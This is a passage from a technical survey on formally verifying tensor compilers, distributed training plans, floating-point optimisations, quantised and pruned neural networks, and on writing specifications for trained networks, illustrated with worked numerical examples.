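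A similar check can make an untrusted search procedure safe to use. *Tenspiler* (Qiu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) translates ordinary loops in C++ or Python into tensor operations. A search procedure generates a tensor program, and an SMT solver checks whether it matches the loop on all inputs. If it doesn't, the search tries another. The search must also find a loop invariant for the solver to use, which is a statement that stays true from one iteration to the next. For a loop that blends two images row by row, the invariant is that the finished rows equal what the tensor program would give for them. Simple pattern-matching rules then convert the proved program into code for one of six software frameworks and chips.

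No proof covers this last conversion. The blending example combines two pixels a and b, each between 0 and 255, with the formula a + b − ab/255. C++ widens 8-bit numbers before multiplying them, so when both pixels are 100 the original program gives 200 − 39 = 161. Tenspiler's version for NumPy, a Python library for arrays, uses the same formula. But images are commonly stored as arrays of 8-bit integers, and if a programmer runs the NumPy version on these, 100 × 100 wraps round to 16. The division then gives 0, and the result is 200. The proof holds for integers of unlimited size, so it does not rule out this difference.

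### Random tests with a known chance of error

Mirage does not work from a fixed list of rewrites. It searches systematically through GPU programs up to a certain size for faster ones that compute the same function. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mirage*, report that it found programs 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as those from existing systems. One of them concerns a common step in language models, which divides a list of numbers x by their root mean square r and then multiplies by a table of weights W. Mirage moved the division to the end:

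(x/r)W = (xW)/r

The GPU can then compute r and xW side by side in a single kernel. On an NVIDIA A100, this kernel was 1.9 times as fast as the handwritten kernels in existing systems.

To check a candidate, Mirage runs it and the original program on the same random inputs. It calculates with integers modulo a prime p because, with floating-point numbers, rounding could make equivalent programs disagree slightly, and agreement on a few inputs would prove little. Modular arithmetic involves no rounding, so equivalent programs always agree.

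This arithmetic also limits how often different programs can agree by chance. A program that only adds and multiplies computes a polynomial in its inputs. If two polynomials of degree at most d are different modulo p, they agree at a random point with probability at most

d/p

With one variable, the difference between the two polynomials is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d. Each root r allows a division by x − r, which lowers the degree by one, so the difference has at most d roots. The two polynomials therefore agree on at most d of the p possible values of x.

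With more variables, one can write the difference in powers of x. The highest power, x^k, has a coefficient c that is a polynomial of degree at most d − k in the other variables. If those variables are chosen at random first, c becomes zero with probability at most (d − k)/p, by the same argument with one variable fewer. If c doesn't become zero, the difference is now a polynomial of degree k in x alone, and a random x makes it zero with probability at most k/p. The difference is therefore zero with probability at most d/p, the sum of the two bounds.

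For example, suppose a faulty optimiser replaces (x + y)² with x² + y². The difference is 2xy, which has degree 2, so with p = 101 a random test misses the error with probability at most 2/101, or 1.98%. The exact probability is 1.97%, because 2xy is zero only when x or y is zero, as in 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs. Three independent tests would all miss the error about eight times in a million. With a prime near two billion, a single test would miss it less than once in a billion.

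The simple bound does not apply to exponentials, which appear in most language models. Mirage handles them with a second prime q that divides p − 1. It calculates exponents modulo q and replaces eˣ with ωˣ modulo p, where ω is a number whose q-th power is 1 modulo p. For example, if p = 7 and q = 3, ω can be 2, because 2³ = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. The rule eˣ⁺ʸ = eˣeʸ still holds when ω replaces e, so rewrites that depend on it pass the test.

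However, each test gives a much weaker guarantee. If the difference between two programs contains k separate exponential terms, a wrong candidate can pass one test with probability up to roughly 1 − 1/k. Wu and colleagues therefore repeat the test, and need on the order of k × ln(1/δ) tests to reduce the chance of accepting a wrong program to δ. For k = 10 and δ of one in a million, this is about 140 tests.

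The theorem covers programs built from division, exponentials and multilinear operations such as matrix multiplication, with at most one exponential on any path from input to output. It does not cover ReLU, because ReLU depends on whether a number is positive, and numbers modulo p have no meaningful sign. Mirage splits a larger network into parts that meet these conditions and optimises each separately. In the clothing classifier, Mirage could check a rewrite of the matrix multiplications between two ReLUs, but not a rewrite that moved a ReLU.

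### Training on many devices

In 2017, Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill built Certigrad, an early attempt at provably correct training software. Training relies on gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the error. They wrote Certigrad in Lean and proved that its gradients were correct on average for networks that include random steps. The proof used exact real numbers, while the running program used floating point and an unverified library for array operations. They used Certigrad to train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate data, with performance comparable to TensorFlow's.

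Large language models are trained on thousands of GPUs, using software with many outside dependencies. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to rebuild all of this software with proofs. *TrainVerify* instead checks the execution plan, which sets out how one round of training divides the calculations among the GPUs and how the GPUs exchange results.

Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and 3 and receives inputs 4 and 5, so its weighted sum is 8 + 15 = 23. If the plan puts each weight on a different GPU, one calculates 8 and the other 15, and they must then add their results, an operation called all-reduce. If the plan omits the all-reduce, each GPU continues with only its partial sum. If the all-reduce includes GPUs working on other training examples, their results are wrongly added to the total. In either case, training can continue without an error message.

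Lu and colleagues found bugs of this general kind in the records of three systems for distributed training: 26 for Megatron-LM, 28 for DeepSpeed and 25 for nnScaler. Such bugs are hard to find by testing because splitting a calculation changes the rounding, which can hide a small error, and because a full-size model cannot be run on one GPU to provide a reference result.

TrainVerify compares the plan for dividing a model across GPUs with the model's definition for a single device. It must show that, for every possible input, the pieces of each original tensor held by the different GPUs combine to give that tensor. Depending on how the plan divides the tensor, the pieces may be identical copies, parts to add together or parts to join end to end.

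The formulas for a whole model would be far too large for a solver. TrainVerify cuts both versions into stages, checks the stages in parallel and links the results, using a record of which pieces came from which tensor. It also replaces the tensors with much smaller ones of the same structure, and a separate argument extends the result to the full size. The idea is that adding 16,384 products in eight equal groups follows the same pattern as adding 16 products that way. Lu and colleagues verified plans for Llama 3 with up to 405 billion parameters and for DeepSeek-V3 with up to 671 billion. Verification took up to half a day for the largest models.

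Another tool, Scalify, checks models that have already been trained. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) reports that Scalify took minutes to verify each of the large models tested, using a six-core processor with 16 GB of memory. The paper reports that TrainVerify takes days for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, which is longer than Lu and colleagues reported. The comparison is also uneven because TrainVerify checks training plans, which include the gradients and weight updates that Scalify's graphs leave out.

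Scalify is one of a group of tools that apply rewrite rules to two graphs to show that they are equivalent. These tools rely on correct rules, since a wrong one could make different graphs appear equal. If a rule is missing, they may fail to show that two equivalent graphs match. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses missing rules by discovering rules during verification, to compare versions of the same model written in different frameworks.

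Developers of training software also still use tests. *AutoParallel*, a system for PyTorch, chooses among the plans its rules allow for dividing the work. Each plan should perform the same computation as a single device, except for the order of additions. *AutoParallel* (2026) tested the resulting programs by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 1,000 steps on 32 GPUs, alongside an existing trainer. Over the last 100 steps, the training loss, a measure of the model's error, differed by 0.80% on average. Changing how the existing trainer divided the work produced a difference of 0.82%. This is good evidence against a serious mistake, but an error with an effect well below 0.8% could go unnoticed. Rounding would not hide such an error from TrainVerify, which uses exact arithmetic.

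### What each method leaves to trust

All of these methods rely on a formal description of the tensor operations, and each leaves different parts of the system unchecked.

| Method | What one successful check covers | Numbers used | Main parts left to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | A rewrite or translation for all programs that meet its conditions | Exact reals in the 2022 rewrites | Rocq's proof kernel, the C compiler, the effects of rounding |
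| TensorRight | One rule, for all ranks and sizes | Exact reals, integers and true/false values | The SMT solver, the transcription of the rule, XLA's own code |
| MLIR validator | One compilation of one program | Abstract floating-point operations | The SMT solver, later stages of compilation |
| Mirage | One optimised program, with a small chance of error | Integers modulo two primes | The choice of layout and memory, the code generator |
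| TrainVerify | One training plan, for all inputs | Exact reals | The solver, the kernels, the communication software, the model's definition |

Mirage's modular arithmetic, like exact real arithmetic, does not model rounding. A rule that replaces a + b − a with b is valid in both, although 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 rather than 1 in 32-bit floating point. The MLIR validator can avoid accepting such a rule because it need not assume that floating-point addition and subtraction cancel.

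A larger gap is that Mirage's equivalence test does not cover memory. Mirage chooses array layouts and plans memory use only after the test, on the grounds that these choices do not affect the result. That is true if the code generator carries them out correctly, which the test does not check. A graph that describes only mathematical values also cannot represent mistakes like the in-place overwriting bugs that Li and colleagues found in torch.compile.

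## Transformations that change the numerical result

In 32-bit floating point, the representable numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸ again:

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

Both expressions equal 1 over the reals. A compiler that regroups a sum using a rule that holds for all real numbers can therefore change what the program prints.

Rounding is not the only cause. Softmax is an operation that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

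softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

For the scores (100, 100), softmax should return (½, ½). But exp(100) is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, and the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The machine replaces exp(100) with infinity, divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number"). Programmers avoid this by first subtracting the largest score from every score. Over the reals this doesn't change the result, because it divides the numerator and denominator by the same amount. The scores become (0, 0), and the machine computes 1/(1 + 1) = ½ for each. An optimiser could delete the subtraction to save time, and a proof over the reals would correctly show that the two versions are equivalent.

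The fused multiply-add, which CompCert normally avoids, computes xy + z with a single rounding. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant decimal digits computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. With separate instructions, it rounds the product from 1.0201 to 1.02, subtracts 1.02 and gets 0. The fused instruction gives the exact answer, 0.0001. The optimised program is faster and more accurate, but it gives a different result from the original.

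### Three meanings of "the same"

The strictest requirement is that both programs return the same bits on every input. An optimiser can still rearrange memory, swap a + b for b + a, or replace 2x with x + x, since none of these affects the rounding. It can't regroup sums or introduce fused multiply-adds.

A looser requirement limits the error. If f is the original function, g the transformed one and X the set of inputs that matter, the goal is to prove that

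for all x in X, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε

When there are several outputs, the bound applies to each. Allowing a bounded difference permits regrouping, lower precision and even the removal of neurons, as long as someone can prove the bound. The bounds add up over successive optimisations, so if g is within 0.01 of f and a further optimisation stays within 0.02 of g, the final program is only guaranteed to be within 0.03 of f. Passes that preserve every bit can follow one another without adding error.

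For a classifier, it may be enough that f and g make the same decision on every input in X. An error bound does not guarantee this, because with ε = 0.02, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 can become 0.49 and 0.51. Equal decisions don't guarantee a small error either, since doubling every score does not change which is highest. The error bound does guarantee the same decision on any input where the highest score in f exceeds every other score by more than 2ε, because that score can fall by at most ε and the others can rise by at most ε.

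A theorem therefore has to state which arithmetic it applies to. TorchLean, by George and colleagues, can interpret a single computation graph over exact reals, 32-bit floating point or intervals. It also includes a proof that FlashAttention, a fused way of computing the attention operation in language models, equals ordinary attention. The proof covers only the two specifications, so GPU kernels that implement them may still produce different bits.

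### Outputs that depend on the batch

A language model writes one token at a time. Even when the serving program always picks the token with the highest score, the same prompt often produces different text on different runs.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab (2025), argues that a language model's results can vary between identical requests because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The number of requests varies with the load, and the batch size affects the result (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many engineers instead blame GPU threads that finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in an unpredictable order. He argues that this explanation is mostly wrong, because a typical run of a language model contains no additions of that kind.

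A server can return different results for the same input because a kernel may split a sum differently for different batch sizes. For example, the exact sum of 10⁸, 1, −10⁸ and 1 is 2. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding the numbers from left to right gives 1. Adding the first two and the last two separately, then combining the results, gives 0. Pairing the first with the third and the second with the fourth gives 2. Each order is repeatable, so a server that receives the same batch twice returns the same bits. But the batch size also depends on other users' requests, which a user cannot control.

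The differences are usually far smaller than in this example, but when the highest-scoring word is chosen, a tiny difference can change which word that is, and every later word depends on it. Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* recounts a test in which 1,000 completions of one prompt were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 continued one way and eight another.

The remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which adds in the same order whatever the batch size, and so can't always use the fastest split for each batch. SGLang, a system for serving language models, has a deterministic mode of this kind. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) compares it with the normal mode over 50 trials. In one test, prompts of different lengths were cut from the same long text and batched at random. The normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs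 for prompts of the same length. The deterministic mode produced a single output in every test, with each of three attention implementations. Fifty trials can't rule out a rare batch that changes the output, but a proof should be feasible, since it only has to show that the order of operations never depends on the batch.

Batch dependence complicates verification because the served model's output depends on the rest of the batch as well as the prompt. The same prompt x can then produce different outputs, so it is impossible to prove that the output always equals f(x) bit for bit. The specification must either include the rest of the batch as an input or give an error bound that holds for every order of operations the kernel might use.

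### Proving a compiler that relaxes the arithmetic

GCC and LLVM, the most widely used compiler frameworks for C, have "fast-math" settings that let them regroup sums, fuse multiplications with additions and assume that NaN never occurs. CompCert preserves floating-point results exactly, so it can't do any of this.

Icing, a small language designed to work with the verified compiler CakeML, keeps the usual form of compiler theorem but changes the meaning of the source program. The programmer marks the expressions that the compiler may optimise, and a marked expression may return any result that rewrites from a fixed list can produce. If the list allows regrouping, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ may return 0 or 1. The theorem states, as CompCert's does, that the compiled program does only what its source allows. Some rewrites need a further condition. For example, the compiler may delete a check for NaN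 only if an analysis shows that NaN can't occur at that point. Otherwise, it could delete the check that would catch the softmax failure.

Icing's theorem does not limit the error, so in the example it would permit either 0 or 1, however much the difference mattered to the rest of the program. *Verified Compilation and Optimization of Floating-Point Programs in CakeML* (Becker, Rabe and colleagues, 2022) adds an error bound in an extension called RealCake. The programmer states the range of the inputs and the largest acceptable error. RealCake optimises the program, then runs a separate analysis that produces a machine-checked proof of the error bound.

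One of their examples is a controller for a jet engine compressor. Engineers have proved that the controller keeps the compressor stable, but that proof treats the controller as a real-valued formula with a limited amount of noise. Becker and colleagues set the limit on rounding error at 2⁻⁵, or about 0.03. Their theorem states that for inputs in the given range, the optimised machine code prints a number w with

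|w − r| ≤ 2⁻⁵

where r is the result of the original formula in exact real arithmetic. The comparison is with the real result and not with what the unoptimised program would have printed, so the compiler gets credit for changes that improve accuracy.

In tests on 51 small numerical programs, RealCake's fast-math rewrites improved performance by 3% on average and by 16% at best. Another new optimisation, which moves constants out of repeatedly executed code and doesn't relax the arithmetic, improved performance by 83% on average. The case for relaxed arithmetic is stronger on a GPU, which has to regroup a long sum to add its parts in parallel.

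RealCake's error analysis handles only straight-line code, without loops or branches, because bounding rounding errors through those remains an open problem. A programmer could unroll the clothing classifier's loops, since their lengths are fixed, but the unrolled code would contain nearly 669,000 multiplications, and each ReLU would still be a branch. Work on mainstream compilers is at an early stage. In *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs*, Tekriwal and Sarracino (2025) use Rocq to prove the fused multiply-add optimisation correct in LLVM for a block of code that computes a × b + c. They call the result preliminary and propose to extend it to more program features and optimisations.

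### Quantised networks

Quantisation stores or computes a network's numbers with fewer bits, which makes the network smaller and faster. Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, for instance, was designed to run 8-bit networks. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) describe a typical quantised neuron, which computes a weighted sum of whole numbers, divides it by a power of two, rounds down, and limits the result to between zero and a fixed maximum. With weights 3 and 2, inputs 5 and 7, and a bias of 1, the sum is 15 + 14 + 1 = 30. Dividing by 4 gives 7.5, which rounds down to 7. If the maximum is 15, the output is 7.

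Extra precision does not always make a network safer. Suppose a neuron adds three inputs, each with weight ⅓, and the classifier chooses "bag" only if the sum exceeds 1. For inputs between 0 and 1 the sum is at most 1, so the classifier never chooses "bag". Now round the weight to a fixed number of binary digits after the point:

| Binary digits | Rounded weight | Largest possible sum | Can the decision change? |
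|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | No |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1.125 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.9375 | No |

The pattern continues, because ⅓ rounds up with an odd number of digits and down with an even number. In 2020, Mirco Giacobbe, Thomas Henzinger and Mathias Lechner reported that robustness need not consistently rise or fall as the number of bits increases. According to Henzinger and colleagues, that study also found networks in practice whose properties depended on the precision. Proving a property for the 8-bit version of a network therefore doesn't prove it for the 4-bit version, or vice versa.

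Verifying the quantised network itself is also harder in one respect. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, which suits solvers for linear constraints, but rounding turns the sloping piece into a staircase with up to 256 steps for an 8-bit output. Henzinger and colleagues therefore gave an SMT solver the exact bit operations and simplified them where they could. For example, if a quick analysis shows that a neuron's sum is never negative, the solver doesn't need to consider the cut-off at zero.

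They tested this on a 6-bit network with 52,650 weights and biases, about a thirteenth as many as the clothing classifier has. On pictures of handwritten digits, the new method settled every robustness question when each pixel could change by the smallest amount tested, and 56% when it could change by four times as much. The older method settled 93% and 1% in the same two cases. On pictures of clothing, the new method settled 87% and 41%. *QVIP* (2022) uses integer linear programming for the same purpose.

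Henzinger and colleagues also proved that searching for a counterexample is PSPACE-hard for quantised networks. The search is NP-complete for ReLU networks over the reals, where finding a counterexample may take extremely long but checking a proposed one is quick. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones. PSPACE includes deciding whether statements that alternate "for every" and "there is" are true, such as "for every a there is a b different from a", where a and b are each 0 or 1.

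Their proof translates such statements into networks. In this example, one neuron always outputs the two-bit number 01, which lists the possible values of a. A second neuron outputs a two-bit number taken from the input, which lists a choice of b for each value of a. The search then looks for an input that makes the two numbers differ in every bit, and 10 does so. If the statement has k "for every" variables, the list has 2ᵏ entries, so the neurons have to hold numbers with 2ᵏ bits. The network's description stays short because it only has to give the number of bits, 2ᵏ, which takes k + 1 digits to write in binary.

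Henzinger and colleagues see this as part of the reason why tools can handle only smaller networks when the networks are quantised. But no real network has neurons of that width. If every number has 8 bits, anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, so the search for one is in NP again. The specification logic Henzinger and colleagues use is also more expressive than most users need, as they acknowledge. The staircase probably better explains why real 8-bit networks are hard to verify.

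### Bounding the difference between two networks

An engineer who has already checked the original network may only need to know that the quantised version stays close to it. Suppose quantisation rounds a single weight of 0.73 to 0.75, and the input x lies between 0 and 1. Both networks receive the same x, so their outputs differ by 0.75x − 0.73x = 0.02x, which is at most 0.02. Calculating the two output ranges separately gives a much looser bound of 0.75. The original output lies between 0 and 0.73 and the new one between 0 and 0.75, so the ranges alone don't rule out an original output of 0 and a new output of 0.75, even though no single x produces both.

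Differential verification carries this idea through a whole network. It passes both networks' values forward layer by layer and keeps a separate bound on their difference. If a value is h₁ in the first network and h₂ in the second, and the next weights are w₁ and w₂, then

w₁h₁ − w₂h₂ = w₁(h₁ − h₂) + (w₁ − w₂)h₂

The first term multiplies the existing difference by the original weight, and the second adds the effect of changing the weight. Suppose the next weight is 1.2 in the original and 1.25 after rounding. The existing difference lies between −0.02 and 0, so the first term lies between −0.024 and 0. The second term is −0.05 times a number between 0 and 0.75, so it lies between −0.0375 and 0. The new difference is therefore at most 0.0615 in size, whereas calculating the two ranges separately would give a bound of 0.9375. A ReLU can't increase the difference between two numbers, so the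 bound still holds after the activation function.

Brandon Paulsen, Jingbo Wang and Chao Wang introduced the method in 2020 with a tool called ReluDiff and refined it the same year in NeuroDiff. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) combines it with zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff. A zonotope expresses each value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If x is 0.5 + 0.5e, the two outputs in the first example are 0.365 + 0.365e and 0.375 + 0.375e. Subtracting them gives −0.01 − 0.01e, which lies between −0.02 and 0. Simple subtraction is enough here, but not when the input to a ReLU could be positive or negative. The tool then has to approximate the ReLU by a straight line and add a new unknown for the error. Each network gets its own unknown, and the two don't cancel when the outputs are subtracted, so the bound on the difference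 is looser. VeryDiff avoids much of this looseness by keeping a third zonotope for the difference itself.

Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff mainly on pruned networks, from which an engineer has removed weights or neurons to save computation. One test compared a digit classifier with two layers of 100 neurons to a version with 5% of its neurons removed. In 352 of 701 cases, VeryDiff proved that pruning changed no score by more than 1 within a small region around a picture. Without the third zonotope, it proved only 23. The general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN proved 175, though it ran on a single processor thread and without a GPU. α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples, compared with VeryDiff's 62. On much smaller networks for aircraft collision avoidance, VeryDiff settled 303 of 306 cases, about half with a proof.

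The largest networks in these tests had three layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 2.9 million weights and biases. On these, Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with NeuroDiff on an easier question about only one of the ten scores. The gains from the method shrank when the networks had four hidden layers instead of two, and as the two networks' weights grew further apart. Teuber and colleagues left out quantised networks because none of the available equivalence tools, including their own, has a sound argument about rounding.

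### When the decision has to match

VeryDiff's bounds on the difference between two networks did not help it prove that the networks always make the same decision. On one set of digit classifiers, the tool proved 885 cases with these bounds and 895 without. Suppose the tool has proved that pruning reduces the lead of the winning score by at most 0.02. If the original lead can be as small as 0, the new lead can be −0.02 and the decision may change, and a tighter bound on the difference would not rule out a change.

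Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original network is confident. Softmax turns its scores into confidences, and if the confidence of class i is at least δ, then for every other class j

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))

This follows from the definition, since the confidences add up to 1, so class j has at most 1 − δ, and the ratio of the two confidences is exp(zᵢ − zⱼ). For δ = 0.9, the lead zᵢ − zⱼ is at least ln 9, about 2.2. Changing each score by up to 1 reduces the lead by at most 2, so class i stays ahead. Each of the 352 proofs above therefore also shows that, within its region, the pruned classifier chooses the same class as the original wherever the original is at least 90% confident.

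The confidence requirement also makes it possible to study much larger regions of inputs, though only for very small networks. For example, networks at CERN's Large Hadron Collider must classify particle collisions so quickly that pruning is attractive. Teuber and colleagues ran 1,600 queries on 40 pruned networks, none with more than 160 hidden neurons. VeryDiff found 77 proofs and 1,427 counterexamples. Many of the counterexamples are unsurprising, because pruning had cut the accuracy of some networks from about 75% to below 40%. The method also relies on the original network's confidence, which may be too high.

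### From small networks to language models

Developers commonly judge a quantised large language model by measuring its error or its benchmark scores on sample texts. Such measurements can show a small error even when the worst-case error, which a proof must cover, is large. Suppose a neuron has 4,096 inputs between −1 and 1, and quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of ⅛. The rounding errors lie between −1/16 and 1/16, with an average size of about 1/32. If every input is 1 or −1 at random, most of the errors cancel, and the neuron's sum typically changes by about 2.3. But if each of these inputs has the same sign as the error in its weight, nothing cancels, and the sum changes by about 4,096/32 = 128.

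Differential verification would give an exact bound of 128, so a better verifier couldn't reduce it. Proving a smaller bound would require a smaller set X that excludes such inputs. But the inputs to a neuron deep inside a language model are the outputs of earlier layers, whose possible combinations are hard to describe.

Measurements on samples avoid this difficulty, but a benchmark score can stay the same even when many answers change. If a model and its quantised version each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, they may have failed on the same 200 questions or on two entirely different sets of 200. In the second case, quantisation has changed 400 answers.

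## Specifying what a trained network should do

An engineer can check a quantised network against the original, but usually has no reference for checking the original, because nobody can fully specify learned behaviour. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the example of a car that must slow down when a stop sign appears in front of it. Writing this requirement as a condition on pixels would mean describing every stop sign, in every position and at every angle. According to the paper, Sanjit Seshia and Dorsa Sadigh argued in 2016 that requirements like this may be impossible to formalise.

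In 2018, Seshia and colleagues surveyed the partial specifications that people use and sorted them into nine overlapping groups, including robustness, monotonicity, fairness and requirements on the whole system around the network. Cordeiro and colleagues use three groups: properties of the region around known inputs, properties that must hold for any input, and properties that depend on what the inputs mean. One can quickly see how much a partial specification leaves open by looking for a useless network that satisfies it.

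### Robustness around one input

Local robustness needs only a known input a and a distance ε. For a picture, it usually takes this form:

for every x, if |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then f chooses the same class for x as for a

Suppose *a* is a picture of a boot with 784 pixels, and each pixel may become up to two grey levels lighter or darker. Each pixel then has up to five possible values, so a proof of robustness covers up to 5⁷⁸⁴ pictures, a number with 548 digits. But a classifier that labels everything as a bag is robust around every picture, so the property is only useful if someone has also checked that the network classifies *a* correctly.

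The distance is a poor measure of whether two pictures show the same thing. If the boot moves one pixel to the right, some pixels along its outline change from black to white. The new picture is far outside the region, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

A proof around one boot also doesn't cover other boots. Ideally, a specification would cover all the inputs that the network will receive in use, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the data manifold. People usually can't define this set mathematically, so they commonly specify a small region around each picture in a dataset instead. A customer's new photograph may well lie outside all of these regions.

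### Rules taken from the task

When the inputs are physical measurements, engineers can write more meaningful rules. The oldest benchmark for network verifiers comes from ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. A network receives five measurements, including the distance to another aircraft, its direction and the speeds of both. It outputs one of five pieces of advice: a strong or weak turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it. Property 3 concerns another aircraft that is directly ahead and approaching:

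if lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for i = 1, …, 5, then f(x) is not "clear of conflict"

The limits l and u express "directly ahead and approaching" as a range for each measurement. This property needs no example inputs, and a pilot could judge whether it makes sense. However, a network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it. The property also covers only one piece of advice, but whether the aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move.

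*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) separates static properties, which concern a single use of the network, from properties of a feedback loop, in which each output affects later inputs. For example, "the temperature must never go above 60 °C" is a property of the loop. A network that controls a cooling tower's fans doesn't output a temperature, so proving it also requires a model of how the tower responds. Writing such requirements precisely takes a safety engineer to state the requirement, a control engineer to make it concrete, and a specialist in formal methods to turn it into logic. Fink and colleagues report that these specialists often misunderstand one another because their fields use different technical language.

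Some useful rules describe something a network can do. For the cooling tower, engineers wanted to know whether the network could ever choose a fan speed between two given values. They gave the verifier the opposite claim, that the speed always lies outside this range. A counterexample would show that some input produces a speed within the range, though not that this input will ever occur.

### Properties of two runs

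Before a database runs a query, it estimates how many rows the query will return. A network that makes this estimate should not give a lower number for customers aged 30 to 50 than for customers aged 30 to 40. This is an example of monotonicity:

for all x and x′, if x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Here x ≤ x′ means that the second query is at least as broad as the first. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes properties of this kind in its benchmarks for database networks and for networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. A network that always estimates zero rows is monotonic, so the database benchmark also requires the prediction error to stay within set limits.

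A common definition of fairness also compares two inputs. If x and x′ differ only in a sensitive feature, such as sex, then f(x) must equal f(x′). A counterexample is a pair of people whom the network treats differently only because of that feature. But a network can satisfy this property and still rely on occupation or first name, which may reveal much the same information.

Robustness becomes a property of two runs if it has to hold around every input instead of one known picture. In this form, it is too strong. Imagine a picture of a boot that fades gradually into a picture of a bag. A classifier that recognises both must change its answer somewhere along the way, and two pictures just before and after the change can be as close together as one likes. No useful classifier is robust everywhere. One remedy is to require the same answer only when the network is confident, as Teuber and colleagues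 did for pruned networks:

for all x and x′, if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i and f is at least 90% confident about x, then f chooses the same class for both

The classifier can now change its answer between boot and bag, provided its confidence falls below 90% first. But a network that is never 90% confident satisfies this property automatically, so users also need to know how often it is that confident on real inputs.

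### Using a second network to define a concept

Xie and colleagues suggest another way to specify behaviour around stop signs. They train a second network g to detect stop signs and use it in the specification of the driving network f:

for every image x, if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

A verifier can check this because both networks compute their outputs with ordinary arithmetic. The proof would cover every possible image, including stop signs that appear in neither network's training data.

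However, the specification now counts something as a stop sign only if g detects it. If snow covers part of a sign and g misses it, the specification does not require f to detect that sign either. If both networks were trained on similar images, they may miss the same signs, and the proof will still succeed. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend that g be trained on different data from f and preferably have a different design. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies could supply such reference networks.

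Xie and colleagues tested the idea on small networks, using a modified version of the verifier Marabou. For each of ten kinds of German traffic sign, g detected that kind of sign, and f had to identify the sign correctly whenever g detected it. The images were 16 by 16 pixels, and f had three hidden layers of 12 neurons. The verifier proved the property for all the traffic-sign networks. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, which timed out. They think the low resolution of the traffic-sign images explains the difference. The property would also hold if g never detected a sign, so a proof like this needs separate evidence that g works.

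A second network, such as an autoencoder, can also restrict a specification to realistic inputs. An autoencoder learns to compress its training examples and reconstruct them. If it reconstructs an input badly, that input is probably unlike the training examples, and the specification can exclude it. This avoids counterexamples that look like random noise, but the autoencoder's mistakes then affect which inputs count as realistic.

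### Vectors and what they stand for

A verifier works only with lists of numbers, while users care about the patients, sentences or roads those numbers represent. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. Their simplest example is a yes-or-no answer that the network receives as 1 or 0. Twenty such answers have about a million (2²⁰) possible combinations, so people often let each number take any value from 0 to 1 instead of listing the cases. A proof for this larger set also holds for the real answers, but a counterexample may be a false alarm, because a value such as 0.97 is neither yes nor no.

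Sentences are harder to handle. Language software first turns a sentence into a vector called an embedding, and sentences with similar meanings tend to have nearby embeddings. In safeNLP, one of the competition's benchmarks, a box in the embedding space represents a sentence's paraphrases, and the classifier should give the same answer throughout the box.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and three paraphrases of a question lie at (1, 4), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The smallest box around them runs from 1 to 3 in the first number and from 1 to 4 in the second. A fourth paraphrase at (3.5, 2) is outside, so a proof about the box does not cover it. A question with a different meaning might lie inside the box, at (1.5, 1.5). The proof would then guarantee that the classifier gives this question the same answer as the paraphrases, which could be wrong. The number of corners doubles with each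 added dimension, so a box in 30 dimensions has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion, and most of them are unlikely to correspond to any sentence.

*NLP Verification* (2024) reports that verified regions can contain sentences with the wrong meaning. It also reports that regions that include more new paraphrases are harder to verify. Building regions from changes that preserve a sentence's meaning looked more promising than choosing them by geometry alone. The paper recommends that researchers publish measures of both errors of meaning and coverage of new paraphrases, alongside the share of regions they verify.

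A property can also have a clear physical meaning and still be too narrow to be useful. MetaRoom, another competition benchmark, tests whether an image classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves slightly. This is closer to what a robot's designer wants to know than a limit on grey levels. But the verifier needs a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. If a dark table edge could cross a pixel as the camera moves, that pixel's range must run from the table's dark shade to the wall's light one. Larger movements give more pixels wide ranges, and the box then includes speckled images that no camera position could produce.

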